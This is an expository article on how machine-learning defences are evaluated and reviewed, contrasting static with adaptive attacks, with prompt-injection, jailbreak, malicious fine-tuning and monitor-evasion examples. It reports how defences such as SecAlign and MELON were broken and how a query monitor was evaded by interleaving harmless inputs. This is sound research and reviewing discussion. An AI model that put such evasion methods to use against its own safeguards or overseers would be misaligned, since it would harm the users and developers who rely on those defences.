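# Adaptive attacks and the peer review of machine-learning defences

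## What a defence paper claims and how it is tested

In machine-learning security, a defence is a change to a model, its training or the software around it that is meant to stop attacks. Researchers who propose a defence usually attack it themselves and publish how often the attacks succeed. An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence. Researchers disagree about whether a paper without an adaptive attack deserves publication, and conference reviewers must take a side whenever they review such a paper.

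SecAlign, for example, is a defence for language models that read text written by strangers. AIhub's *Defending against prompt injection with structured queries (StruQ) and preference optimization (SecAlign)* (2025) gives the example of a model that recommends restaurants based on Yelp reviews. Somebody plants an instruction in a review of Restaurant A, which has poor ratings, and the model recommends it. In *SecAlign* (2024), the developers collect sets of three texts, which are an input with a planted instruction, a good response that answers the user, and a bad response that obeys the planted instruction. They then fine-tune the model (train it further) until it favours the good response. After this training, more than a dozen known attacks, all written without computer search, succeeded around 0% of the time.

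A reviewer who reads that figure might ask what happens when the attacker knows about the triples. The SecAlign team had a partial answer, because they had also run attacks in which a program searches for wording that works, and these succeeded less than 15% of the time. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested a later model from the same line of work, Meta SecAlign. On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for AI agents, the benchmark's fixed attacks had succeeded 2% of the time. A search that adjusted its attacks to the model's responses succeeded 96% of the time. This result covers one model on one benchmark, but the argument over adaptive attacks is about gaps of this size.

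### Four kinds of attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define it for images using the label $c(x)$ that a classifier gives to image $x$ and the true label $c^*(x)$. An altered image $x'$ is an adversarial example if the distance $\mathcal{D}(x,x')$ is small and $c(x') \neq c^*(x)$. One common distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.031 lets each value change by about eight steps on a 256-level scale, and the picture looks the same to a person.

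A jailbreak is a prompt with which a user gets a language model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse, usually harmful content. People often confuse this with prompt injection, in which an outsider works against the user, rather than the user against the developer. The outsider hides instructions in data that the model reads, such as an email or a web page, to divert the model from the user's task. The model may then leak private data or delete files.

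Malicious fine-tuning attacks the model itself. Someone who has the weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's behaviour), or who can use a training interface, trains the model on harmful data until its safeguards fail. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) note that companies increasingly release weights to the public, so anyone with enough computing power can attempt this. Image classifiers never posed this problem in a serious form. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that anyone allowed to retrain a classifier could trivially ruin its accuracy. With a language model, the attacker wants to extract harmful information and need not care what happens to the model's other abilities.

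### Where a defence sits

A training-based defence changes the model's weights, usually by training on examples of attacks paired with the desired behaviour. The developers may fix the list of examples beforehand, or the training program may generate new ones against the current model at every step. Researchers call both methods adversarial training, which causes some confusion because a model trained on a fixed list is never trained on attacks aimed at its own weak points.

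Other defences do not change the model's weights. A prompting defence adds words to the model's input. Prompt Sandwiching, for example, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. A filtering defence puts a separate detector before or after the model and substitutes a stock refusal for anything the detector flags. System design limits the actions that the surrounding software will carry out. An email assistant might, for instance, be unable to write to an address that first appeared in an incoming message, which reduces the damage the model can do if it follows an injected instruction.

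Training-based defences depend more heavily on generalisation than other kinds do. Developers can show the model only so many attacks, and they rely on the resistance it learns from those carrying over to attacks it has never seen. A low success rate for attacks that resemble the training examples is weak evidence that it will.

### The threat model

No defence holds against an attacker who can do anything, so a paper needs a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and resources. USENIX, the association behind one of the main security conferences, requires one in every submission on the security of machine learning. In the restaurant case, the attacker wants the model to follow the planted instruction. The attacker can write a review but cannot change the developer's prompt or the model, both of which AIhub lists as trusted.

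For access to the model, Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels:

- **White-box.** The attacker has the architecture and the weights, can watch the model's internal states, and can compute gradients, which tell how the output would shift with each small change to the input.
- **Black-box with scores.** The attacker can send any input and gets back the model's numerical scores for the possible labels or for the possible next pieces of text.
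- **Black-box with text only.** The attacker can send any input but sees only the finished text, or a single label.

An attacker with access to gradients can work out which direction to change an input. One who sees only scores can still tell whether a change brought the attack closer to success, while one who sees only text has to judge progress from the replies. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so should never do worse.

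An attacker's knowledge of a defence is separate from their access to the model. They may have read every detail of the defence in the published paper and still see only the text that the running model produces. Athalye and colleagues say that a convincing threat model must at least assume that the attacker knows the architecture and training algorithm and can send queries.

They also oppose artificial limits on the attacker's computing power. A defence that takes ten seconds to break, they write, is no more robust than one that takes one second. Nasr and colleagues extend the point to attacks that take a day on a cluster of graphics processors. They contrast these with attacks in cryptography, which would need more computation than any existing technology can deliver. Limits on computing power matter a good deal in malicious fine-tuning. Zloczower and colleagues point out that researchers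 in that area typically test defences against a fixed amount of training, although an attacker who holds the weights can train for longer.

### Attack success rate and robust accuracy

Papers on language models mostly report an attack success rate, the share of attempts or test cases in which the attacker reaches the stated goal. The two shares can differ widely. Suppose a team tries ten attacks on each of 50 test cases, and 30 of the 500 attempts succeed, spread over 20 cases. The rate is 6% per attempt but 40% per case, and the per-case rate is more relevant when an attacker can keep trying.

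Papers on classifiers mostly report robust accuracy, which is the share of inputs the model still labels correctly when an attacker may alter each one within a set limit. If a classifier labels 950 of 1,000 unaltered images correctly, and 470 after the attacker has altered them, its ordinary accuracy is 95% and its robust accuracy is 47%. The robust accuracy figure means little without the limit and the attacker's level of access to the model. As an example of a complete claim, Athalye and colleagues give 90% accuracy against a white-box attacker who may change each pixel by at most 0.031.

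Any measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, since a better attack might have fooled more images. Running several attacks helps, provided the authors combine them properly. Take ten images, all of which the classifier normally gets right. Attack A fools images 1 to 4, leaving 60% accuracy, and attack B fools images 4 to 8, leaving 50%. A paper might report the 50%. But a real attacker would choose the better attack for each image and fool eight of the ten, which leaves 20%. In symbols, let $f(a(x))$ be 1 if the classifier still gets image $x$ right after attack $a$, and 0 otherwise. The number to report is

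$$\operatorname{mean}_{x}\ \min_{a}\ f(a(x)), \quad\text{rather than}\quad \min_{a}\ \operatorname{mean}_{x}\ f(a(x)).$$

Anyone can check whether a classifier's label is wrong, but success against a language model is often a matter of opinion, because someone has to decide whether free text is harmful. Researchers commonly give that job to another language model, and Rando and colleagues identify several problems with this. Many of these automatic judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. An attack that fools the defended model may also fool the judge, in which case it is recorded as a failure. In the extreme case, developers build the judge into their defence as a filter, which guarantees a perfect score.

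### What makes an attack adaptive

Athalye and colleagues defined an adaptive attack as one constructed after a defence "has been completely specified", using knowledge of how the defence works and restricted only by the threat model. Later work cites this definition, which comes from a study that broke six of nine recently accepted image defences completely and a seventh partially. They wrote that any defence proposal must include an attempt at such an attack.

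The timing of an attack matters as much as the attacker's knowledge. Suppose a team trains a model on known attacks, designs a new attack that defeats it, adds examples of that attack to the training data and trains the model again. The new attack now fails. It was adaptive against the old model, but the retrained model is a different defence, for which it is just another known attack. Under the 2018 rule, if researchers change a defence after testing it, an adaptive attack has to take account of the changed version. Athalye and colleagues compare this final attack to the test data in ordinary machine learning, which researchers hold back until they have finished adjusting the model.

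Nasr and colleagues complain that when researchers do run search programs against language-model defences, they tend to take a general-purpose program from earlier work and apply it unchanged. Such an attack is static, or non-adaptive, like one from a fixed list, no matter how much computing power it uses.

The reason for giving the attacker full knowledge dates from 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Too many people handle a design for it to stay secret, and replacing it is slow, while a key is small and easy to change. Security researchers call the idea that security should not depend on hiding the design Kerckhoffs's principle. The principle still allows some secrets. For example, Athalye and colleagues let a defence that uses random numbers keep secret the values it draws at run time,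 and tell the attacker only the distribution they come from.

Nasr and colleagues measured how much secrecy helped one defence against prompt injection, MELON. It runs the model twice, the second time with a neutral request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if any of the same actions appear in both runs. It works best if the attacker does not know about the second run. Their search program beat MELON 76% of the time without any information about the defence, and 95% of the time with full knowledge of the paper and the code. Secrecy therefore reduced the attacker's success rate by 19 percentage points, but MELON lost that protection when the paper describing it was published.

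### How a paper gets judged

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, of which NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are the best known. All three review papers in a similar way. Authors submit a paper without their names on it, and anonymous volunteer reviewers score it and write comments. The authors respond in a rebuttal, the reviewers discuss the paper, and an area chair (a researcher who oversees a batch of papers) recommends acceptance or rejection. At ICLR, the chair bases this decision on the reviews, the authors' response, the discussion and the chair's own assessment, rather than on scores alone (ICLR, 2025). The 2026 conference had 19,525 valid submissions and accepted 27.4% of them; 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, about four per submission (ICLR, 2026).

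ICML asks reviewers whether a paper's claims are well supported and its experiments well designed. NeurIPS also asks whether claims are well supported. Neither set of general criteria mentions adaptive attacks, so a reviewer who wants one has to raise it under the question about claims. The reviewer also decides how much its absence should count. On ICML's six-point scale, "limited evaluation" is an example of a weakness that a paper rated 4 (weak accept) may have, and "weak evaluation" is an example of a reason to rate a paper 2 (reject).

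Authors who receive the request have little time to meet it. ICML's 2026 discussion period lasted two weeks, as did ICLR's for its 2027 conference. NeurIPS (2026) lets authors describe new results in the rebuttal but not upload a revised paper, and the original submission remains the basis for the recommendation. ICLR lets authors update the manuscript during review.

ICLR is also the most open of the three, because it makes all submissions, reviews and authors' names public, even for rejected or withdrawn papers. NeurIPS and ICML publish the reviews of accepted papers, but publish those of rejected papers only if the authors agree. Most of the available evidence on why reviewers reject defences is therefore at ICLR.

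Defence papers also go to security conferences such as the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), USENIX Security and the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS). USENIX Security sends out early rejections about six weeks after the deadline and allows a week for rebuttals on the remaining papers. Some accepted papers then go through shepherding, in which a reviewer supervises the last corrections. In 2026 USENIX Security stopped offering major revisions and capped shepherding at two weeks, which leaves little time to design and run a new attack. IEEE S&P has no conditional acceptance and judges papers essentially as they stood at the deadline. With each accepted paper it publishes a meta-review that gives the reviewers' reasons for accepting it and any remaining concerns, which can include doubts about how the defence was tested. The authors may add a reply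 of under 500 words, and the shepherd removes a concern if the final version deals with it.

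## The case for rejecting defences tested only against fixed attacks

Some reviewers will not accept a claim of robustness that rests on fixed attacks alone, however low the success rate. Their argument has four premises:

1. A paper that calls a defence secure makes a claim about every attack that its threat model allows.
2. A static test tries a small number of those attacks.
3. A real attacker chooses an attack after studying the defence, and can look for one that the test left out.
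4. Authors have to support the claims they publish.

If all four hold, a paper with only a static test has not supported its claim of security, even if nobody has broken the defence yet. Some people who build defences agree. Fidel, Bitton and colleagues (2020), who proposed a new way to train image classifiers in *Adversarial Robustness via Stochastic Regularization of Neural Activation Sensitivity*, called adaptive evaluation a "mandatory step" before publication and said that a defence that cannot handle adaptive attacks amounts to security by obscurity.

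### Average case and worst case

Let $A$ be the set of attacks that the threat model allows, and let $s(a)$ be the probability that attack $a$ succeeds. A static test draws its attacks from some source $Q$, such as a public benchmark, and estimates an average. The claim of security is about a maximum:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim Q}\,[s(a)] \quad\text{as against}\quad \max_{a \in A}\, s(a).$$

The average can be close to 0 while the maximum is close to 1. It only takes one attack in $A$ that works well and that $Q$ rarely or never produces.

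*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails on one random input in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure, so this system would almost certainly pass them all, as would one that never fails. Somebody who searches for the failure may well find it. The paper therefore calls robustness a "negative goal", because demonstrating it would require showing that no attack gets through, which no experiment can do. As Nasr and colleagues put it, the most an evaluation can do is fail to prove that the defence is broken, which means that the evaluation's value depends on how hard somebody tried to break the defence.

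The burden of proof falls on the authors rather than the reviewer because the authors are making the claim and know the design best. Nasr and colleagues advise academics to spend some time attacking their own defence by hand, since they are often in the best position to find its weaknesses.

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), shows how much the choice of attack can affect a test's result. It describes tests on an agent running an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted known prompt injections much better than its predecessor did. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, using some of the tasks in one AgentDojo environment, and tried them on tasks they had held back. The strongest existing attack had succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest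 new one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in three other environments they had not been written for.

Other measurements give smaller gaps. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, tested seven defences on a small open model, Qwen3-4B. Averaged across the defences, the most successful static attack on each succeeded 21.7% of the time and the most successful adaptive attack 41.8%. These figures probably still overstate the gap, because the static one covers 420 test cases, while the adaptive one covers 40 that the researchers picked from among the vulnerable cases to save compute.

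### What a clean result rules out

Suppose the authors of a defence run 100 attacks and none succeeds. If each attack independently has probability $p$ of success, the chance that all 100 fail is $(1-p)^{100}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.03.$$

If the true success rate were above about 3%, the authors would have seen at least one success more than 95% of the time, so 3% is their 95% upper bound. For $n$ attempts without a success, the bound is approximately $3/n$, which gives 0.3% for 1,000 attempts. Medical researchers use the same rule for drug trials in which no patient suffers a given side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who review such trials, warns that finding no events does not show that a drug is safe, and advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked.

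If attacks succeed at a rate right at the 3% bound, there is a 95% chance that at least one of the next 100 will get through. This follows from how we calculated the bound. A defence can therefore stop all 100 attacks in a test and still be almost certain to let through at least one of the next 100, even if these are no cleverer than the ones before.

The calculation also assumes that later attacks come from the same source as the tested ones. The bound limits only the average over $Q$, so it does not cover an attack that $Q$ would never produce. Running 10,000 attacks from the benchmark would lower the bound to 0.03%, but the bound still would not cover such an attack.

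The 100 attempts may not be independent. Benchmarks often produce many test cases by applying a few templates to many tasks. If the 100 attacks come from ten templates, and each template works either everywhere or nowhere, there are only ten independent observations and the upper bound is 26%.

Better statistics can extend a static result to many more attacks of the same kind. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that a jailbreak that fails once may still work occasionally if someone repeats it. They measure this small probability for each prompt in a test set, look at how quickly the largest values grow as the set gets bigger, and extrapolate. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. In principle, a developer could use this method to learn from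 100 failed jailbreaks whether any of 10,000 others is likely to succeed. But Jones and colleagues say they assume that both sets come from the same distribution, so their method can't cover a new kind of attack. Their misuse experiments also assume adversaries who do not adapt.

### What happens over many tries

An attacker can usually try more than once. If each try independently succeeds 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is

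$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%,$$

and in 300 tries it is about 95%.

Successful attacks can also be reused. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long competition in which people attacked agents built on 22 leading models. Of the 1.8 million prompt injections they submitted, over 60,000 worked, or about 3%. The organisers built a benchmark from this data, and its attacks succeed nearly 100% of the time across all the agents they tested. An attacker who can read about other people's successes can therefore do better than 3%.

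The 63% figure holds only if attempts are independent, and often they aren't. CAISI ran each of five malicious tasks 25 times, and the average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. If every attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, the rate would have reached practically 100%. The actual rise was smaller because some tasks succeeded far more often than others, and repeating an attack that almost never works does little good.

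An average success rate of 1% per try doesn't determine how many harmful requests will eventually get through. If every request has a 1% chance on each try, an attacker who tries each one 100 times will succeed with 63% of them. If instead one request in 100 always gets through and the others never do, the attacker will succeed with 1% of them, however many tries they make. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model the cases in between by assuming that the chances for different requests follow a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The share of requests still blocked after $N$ tries then shrinks roughly in proportion to $N^{-\alpha}$. With an average of 1% and $\alpha = 0.5$, the attacker succeeds with about 43% of requests after 100 tries.

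The single-try success rate is therefore a poor guide to the result of many tries, and it can rank attacks in the wrong order. Feng and colleagues compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, and the one with the lower single-try rate had overtaken the other by the fifteenth try. By fitting the Beta distribution to 100 tries per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

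For a given average success rate, differences between requests can only lower the share that succeed after repeated tries, so 63% is the maximum in this example. These differences don't protect against an attacker who would accept success on any request, because one try at each of 100 randomly chosen requests still gives a 63% chance of at least one success. If the attacker learns from each failure, the tries are no longer independent and later ones are more likely to work, which no calculation from a static success rate accounts for.

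### Why training-based defences attract more suspicion

Developers of a training-based defence usually choose both the training attacks and the test attacks. If the two sets are alike, the model can score well just by learning what those attacks look like. Carlini and colleagues warned in 2019 that testing a model with the attack used to train it is likely to overestimate its robustness. This holds even if that attack was the strongest known, because it is probably no longer the strongest against the trained model.

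Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, looked for such heuristics in models trained with SecAlign and with StruQ, an earlier defence of the same type. They put two harmless exam questions into one prompt and counted how often the model refused each. On questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the original Llama 3 model refused 0.5% of the first questions and 4% of the second. After StruQ training, it refused 6% of the first and 90% of the second. Another model, Mistral, refused 1% of the first and 90% of the second after SecAlign training. Li and colleagues think the models had learned to treat whatever comes late in a prompt as suspect, because the attacks in the training data tend to come late.

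They also tested whether words common in attacks made the models refuse harmless prompts, with mixed results. The Llama 3 models refused 12% of such prompts after StruQ training and 16% after SecAlign training, compared with 7% for the original, but Mistral with SecAlign refused none. None of these experiments included attacks, so they are indirect evidence about security. Still, if a model recognises attacks partly by their position, we have little reason to expect it to stop an attack placed elsewhere.

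Training a model on more attacks can still leave it vulnerable to attacks it hasn't seen, as He and colleagues found with Qwen3-4B. They had a second model generate attacks on it and added these to the usual training examples. The second model was rewarded for successful attacks, so it kept producing variations on two templates that worked. Training on these attacks lowered the average success rate of fixed attacks left out of the training from 33.3% to 19.6%. But the rate for one family of unseen attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%, and an adaptive search still succeeded 40% of the time.

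He and colleagues then rewarded the attacking model for finding strategies unlike its earlier ones, and trained the defended model to check whether each action followed from the user's request. Six adaptive attacks on the new defence each succeeded less than 10% of the time, with averages of 2.92% and 3.75% for two models. So a training-based defence does not have to memorise a style of attack. This is credible for the new defence because its developers let attackers adapt to it, and a low score on fixed attacks would not have been enough evidence.

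Developers sometimes compromise by testing on families of attacks that they kept out of the training data. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, distinguishes this from a renewed attack on the finished defence. Held-out attacks show whether resistance carries over to other attacks in a known collection. This guards against the crudest form of memorisation, but the held-out attacks are also fixed, and nobody designed them to beat the new model.

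### What weak evidence costs

If a reviewer lets a weak evaluation through, the people who rely on the paper bear the consequences. A company that reads of a 2% attack success rate may let an assistant open its customers' emails and act on them, which it would not do if it knew of an attack that works nearly every time. Nasr and colleagues say that success on static tests gives a false sense of security. In their experience, a defence that stops almost every attack in a public benchmark often falls more easily than most to a new one.

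An inflated robustness figure also harms other researchers, who copy the design or use the figure as a baseline that their own work has to beat. If a classifier has a published robust accuracy of 90% but a true figure of 5%, a competing defence that really achieves 50% will look like a step backwards, and a reviewer may reject it for that reason. Carlini and colleagues tell authors to check that nobody has broken the defences they compare against, but this only helps if somebody has tried to break them.

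Few people try to break published defences, and the work is slow. When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined the image defences of 2018, they spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them. The developers already had working code and trained models, and could have run the attacks with much less effort. When a conference accepts a defence without an adaptive test, it leaves the test to volunteers, who have to do more work to run it.

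Nicholas Carlini, who has broken many published defences, described where this leads in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk he gave to AI alignment researchers around 2024. He called the history of his field a "cautionary tale". Alignment researchers, he said, can easily make a model look aligned in normal use, but they want it to be aligned in the worst case. He said researchers on adversarial examples had faced this problem for ten years and had made very little progress, despite writing over 9,000 papers.

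Carlini's main example was a defence for image classifiers published that year at IEEE S&P. The defended classifier labelled 92% of ordinary images correctly. When he ran the authors' own attack, which follows the gradient in the direction that should make the classifier worse, accuracy rose to 100% on the images he used. The authors gave an explanation for this in their paper. Carlini changed one character in the code to reverse the attack's direction, and accuracy fell to 5%.

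He admitted that this was a single anecdote, and that a critic can always pick an easy target. So he also showed how the best accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, had changed over time under a strong set of attacks from 2020. It had risen steadily up to that year and then levelled off. This is more of a problem for the case for strict reviewing than he suggested, because good tests did not give the field good defences. But they did let researchers see that progress had nearly stopped, which they could not have learned from papers that each reported success against old attacks.

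Carlini expected language-model defences to be harder to test than image defences, because harm is difficult to define and an attacker has to search over words, where gradients are less useful than with pixels. He said he could judge an image defence in two days, but didn't think anyone knew how to do this for a language model. If that were literally true, it would have been unreasonable for reviewers to demand adaptive tests, because no author could have provided them. That is less true now. In 2025 he and others broke twelve language-model defences with attacks adapted to each.

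Rando and colleagues, including Carlini, accept that newer models may well be harder to attack than older ones in the average case, but argue that worst-case security has barely improved. Weak evaluations make it hard to tell average-case progress from worst-case progress.

### What the argument does not prove

A static test does not establish whether a defence is secure, and a defence tested only that way may still hold up against adaptive attacks. *AutoDojo* (2026) is a benchmark that searches for prompt injections adapted to each defence. It more than doubled the static attack's success rate against a defence called DRIFT on all three models tested, but the rates rose only from 2.6% to 6.4%, from 3.9% to 9.0% and from 0.3% to 1.5%. DRIFT held up fairly well, and a reviewer who took the lack of an adaptive test as a sign that it must fail would have been wrong.

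Many defences that limit what the surrounding software can do have still been tested mostly on static benchmarks, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026). Some developers have attacked their own systems, but nobody has yet put all these defences through an independent adaptive evaluation. Their design may well make them safer than trained models, but static benchmarks can't show whether it does.

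A more serious objection is that the argument would also rule out adaptive evaluations, since they too try a finite number of attacks and cannot establish a claim about all of them. Some adaptive attacks also perform poorly. In *AutoDojo*, the adaptive search did worse than the fixed attack in a few cases, mostly against defences that were already weak.

Supporters of the strict standard can reply that some tests provide stronger evidence than others. Suppose a reviewer thinks that one new defence in ten is sound, and that sound defences pass every test. If nine in ten unsound defences would also pass a static test, a pass raises the reviewer's confidence that a defence is sound from 10% to 11%. If only one in ten would survive a serious adaptive attack, surviving it raises that confidence to 53%. These numbers are invented, but the assumed pass rate for static tests is plausible, given that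 most of the twelve defences broken in 2025 had reported near-zero attack success rates. The reply works only if the adaptive attack is serious, because most unsound defences would survive a half-hearted one, so surviving it would be little more informative than passing a static test.

### Three grounds for rejection

"No adaptive attack" can stand for three different complaints in a review, and they call for different evidence.

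The claim may be false. To say so, a reviewer needs an attack that stays within the threat model and works better than the paper says any attack can. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence that is claimed to resist changes up to a certain size, by one measure of size. An attack that is small only by another measure may show that the defence is of limited use, but it doesn't refute the claim.

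More often the claim is unsupported. A reviewer can show this without a working attack by pointing out, for example, that the authors claim security against prompt injection but tested only a dozen known injections. The authors can fix this by running adaptive attacks or claiming less.

A paper that claims less may be correct but minor. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) proposes a detector for unsafe prompts and includes an adaptive attack on it. The attack succeeded on 49 of 50 harmful requests to one model and 47 of 50 to another, and the detector flagged none of them, although the attack did not target the detector. The paper therefore claims only that the detector finds new unsafe inputs from people who don't adapt to it, and does not claim robustness to attackers who do. That narrower claim does not need an adaptive test to support it.

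A reviewer may decide that a defence tested only against fixed attacks contributes too little to publish. Carlini and colleagues would probably agree, since they consider tests against non-adaptive attacks to be "of very limited utility". Rando and colleagues want papers to state whether they aim at real-world security or scientific understanding, and reviewers to judge them by that aim. A paper that introduces a useful dataset or explains why a model fails might be worth publishing even if its defence would not survive a determined attacker.

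The four premises support rejecting a paper only when its claim goes beyond its evidence. A reviewer who thinks a claim is false still has to produce an attack that breaks the defence, and one who thinks a modest claim is too minor has to argue that separately.

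## The case for accepting evidence from limited attackers

Reviewers who insist on adaptive attacks have in mind an attacker who has read the paper, understands the design and keeps trying until something works. Critics of this standard, several of whom work at technology or security companies, say that most systems rarely face such an attacker. They think a defence that stops ordinary attackers can be worth publishing even if an expert could break it.

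### What real attackers do

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for adversarial examples in the logs of a commercial detector of phishing pages. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and sent 9,174 with uncertain classifications to human analysts. The researchers went through about half of these to find 100 that somebody might have built to fool the detector. The attackers had blurred, cropped or stretched the logo of the company they were imitating, or left out its name. The researchers thought it unlikely that anybody had computed a gradient to make these pages, though they could not rule it out.

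The study covered only pages that the detector had classified with low confidence, so it would have missed any malicious page that the detector confidently classified as harmless. This makes it good evidence that simple tricks are common, but much weaker evidence that expert attacks are rare. The study also included a search of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of over 1,600 reports of AI failures. The term "evasion" returned two reports and "adversarial machine learning" six, but this search could also have missed attacks, because a victim has to notice an attack before anyone can report it.

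Attackers also have an economic reason to use cheap tricks. Professional spammers earn very little from each post, so they have to post in bulk, and imitating a normal user carefully would usually cost them more than it earned. In an online discussion that Apruzzese and colleagues reprint, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, said that finding an adversarial example costs a criminal little compared with building a tool that produces many different attacks with nothing obvious in common. He bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within a few hours if someone used them at scale.

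Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, complain that reviewers let papers about attacks assume almost anything. Their example is a 2023 USENIX Security paper's attack on a model that detects suspicious access to hospital records. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who can inspect the model and knows some or all of the week's access logs. Thirty per cent of one week's logs would be about 24,700 requests, while a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would know of about 140 requests. To learn the rest, the attacker would need help from the hospital's technical staff, who could bypass the model anyway. Eykholt and colleagues argue that when reviewers accept such attackers as realistic, they force defences to solve problems that passwords, access controls and monitoring should already have solved.

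The obvious objection is that attackers improve. SecurityWeek reports that Google researchers searched the public web for prompt injections and found the attempts relatively unsophisticated. But malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Google's researchers, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. Google expects these attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because AI systems are now more valuable targets and attackers have begun to automate their work. A scan of public pages also misses anything attackers send by email or hide in private documents.

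Attacks on language models don't need much sophistication either. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's red team (staff who attack the company's products to find weaknesses) reports that basic techniques often work as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a similar result from a 2020 contest between malware detectors and attackers. The winning detector, which had a layer designed to defend against attackers who adapt to its answers, stopped 77% of the malware that contestants submitted. But the winning attackers used a simple, already known trick to get all 50 of their samples past every detector.

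This considerably weakens the argument from lazy attackers. An adaptive attack can be as simple as one well-chosen sentence. The evidence that real attackers don't compute gradients is a good reason to doubt tests that rely on gradients alone, but it doesn't show that real attackers stick to a fixed list of attacks when those attacks stop working. Somebody had altered the phishing pages to get past detectors, which suggests that real attackers do change their methods.

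### Raising the attacker's cost

Apruzzese and colleagues say that the purpose of security is to make attacks more expensive, because anyone with enough resources can break any system. On this view, reviewers shouldn't ask whether an attack exists, but how much the defence adds to its price. If each attempt costs the attacker $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, the expected cost of one success is

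$$\frac{c}{p}.$$

The same defence can be nearly useless or very effective, depending on what an attempt costs. Suppose a defence lowers $p$, the chance that an attempt succeeds, from 20% to 5%, which makes a success four times as expensive on average. If an attempt costs one cent, the average cost of a success rises from 5 cents to 20 cents, which will deter hardly anyone. If each attempt uses up a $50 account, whether or not it succeeds, the average cost rises from $250 to $1,000, and many attacks will no longer be worthwhile.

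Eykholt and colleagues want defenders to penalise attackers' failed attempts. They compare an image classifier that answers unlimited queries to a login page that allows unlimited password guesses. They attacked a classifier trained on adversarial examples in two ways, one using its gradients and the other using only its scores. Both attacks succeeded in all 100 trials, with the gradient attack averaging about 21 queries and the score attack about 72. The researchers then added Blacklight, a monitor that raises an alarm if a new query is nearly identical to any of the last 50. With Blacklight in place, the gradient attack succeeded before detection in 7 of 100 trials and the score attack in 13.

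They also tried the obvious way round the monitor, sending harmless images between the attacking ones. With 35 rounds of harmless images, the two attacks succeeded 25 and 23 times. With longer gaps they succeeded almost every time, because the monitor no longer held the earlier queries in memory. Eykholt and colleagues point out that the attacker has to make extra queries and guess how long the monitor's memory is. But a guess that is too high only wastes some queries, so keeping the length secret doesn't help much. They acknowledge that the monitor is also no use against someone who trains a copy of the model and practises on that.

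This experiment is a reasonable model for a paper about attacker effort because it shows what the attacker has to do, how the defence fails and some idea of how much effort the attack takes. But Eykholt and colleagues could learn how much effort was needed only by attacking their own monitor with knowledge of how it works. A static test would have shown 7 and 13 successes and missed the easy way around the monitor.

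### A defence as one layer among several

A partial defence may also be useful when combined with others. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how Facebook stops spam with four successive layers, which check for automated behaviour, fake or stolen accounts, unusual activity and finally forbidden content. Researchers usually study the last layer, the content classifier. An attacker has to get past all four, and one who fails typically can't tell which layer stopped them. A classifier that experts can fool may still be good enough for the few cases that reach it.

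The arithmetic is attractive. If each of $k$ layers lets through a share $q$ of attacks, independently of the others, then out of $N$ attacks about

$$N q^k$$

get through. When $q$ is 10%, three layers reduce a thousand attacks to one, and six layers do the same for a million. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025), which models layered defences against many independent attackers, comes to a similar conclusion. Relatively small improvements in the number or quality of layers may be enough to offset exponential growth in the number of attackers.

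All this depends on the layers failing independently, which they may not do if they rely on the same model or make the same mistake. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) tests a two-layer defence and measures how much each layer contributes. The first layer puts markers around the user's message, tells the model to treat everything between them as data, and adds a reminder to behave safely. The second layer has the same model check its answer without the user's message, so the attacker's prompt can't influence the check directly. If the model classifies the answer as harmful, the user gets a refusal instead.

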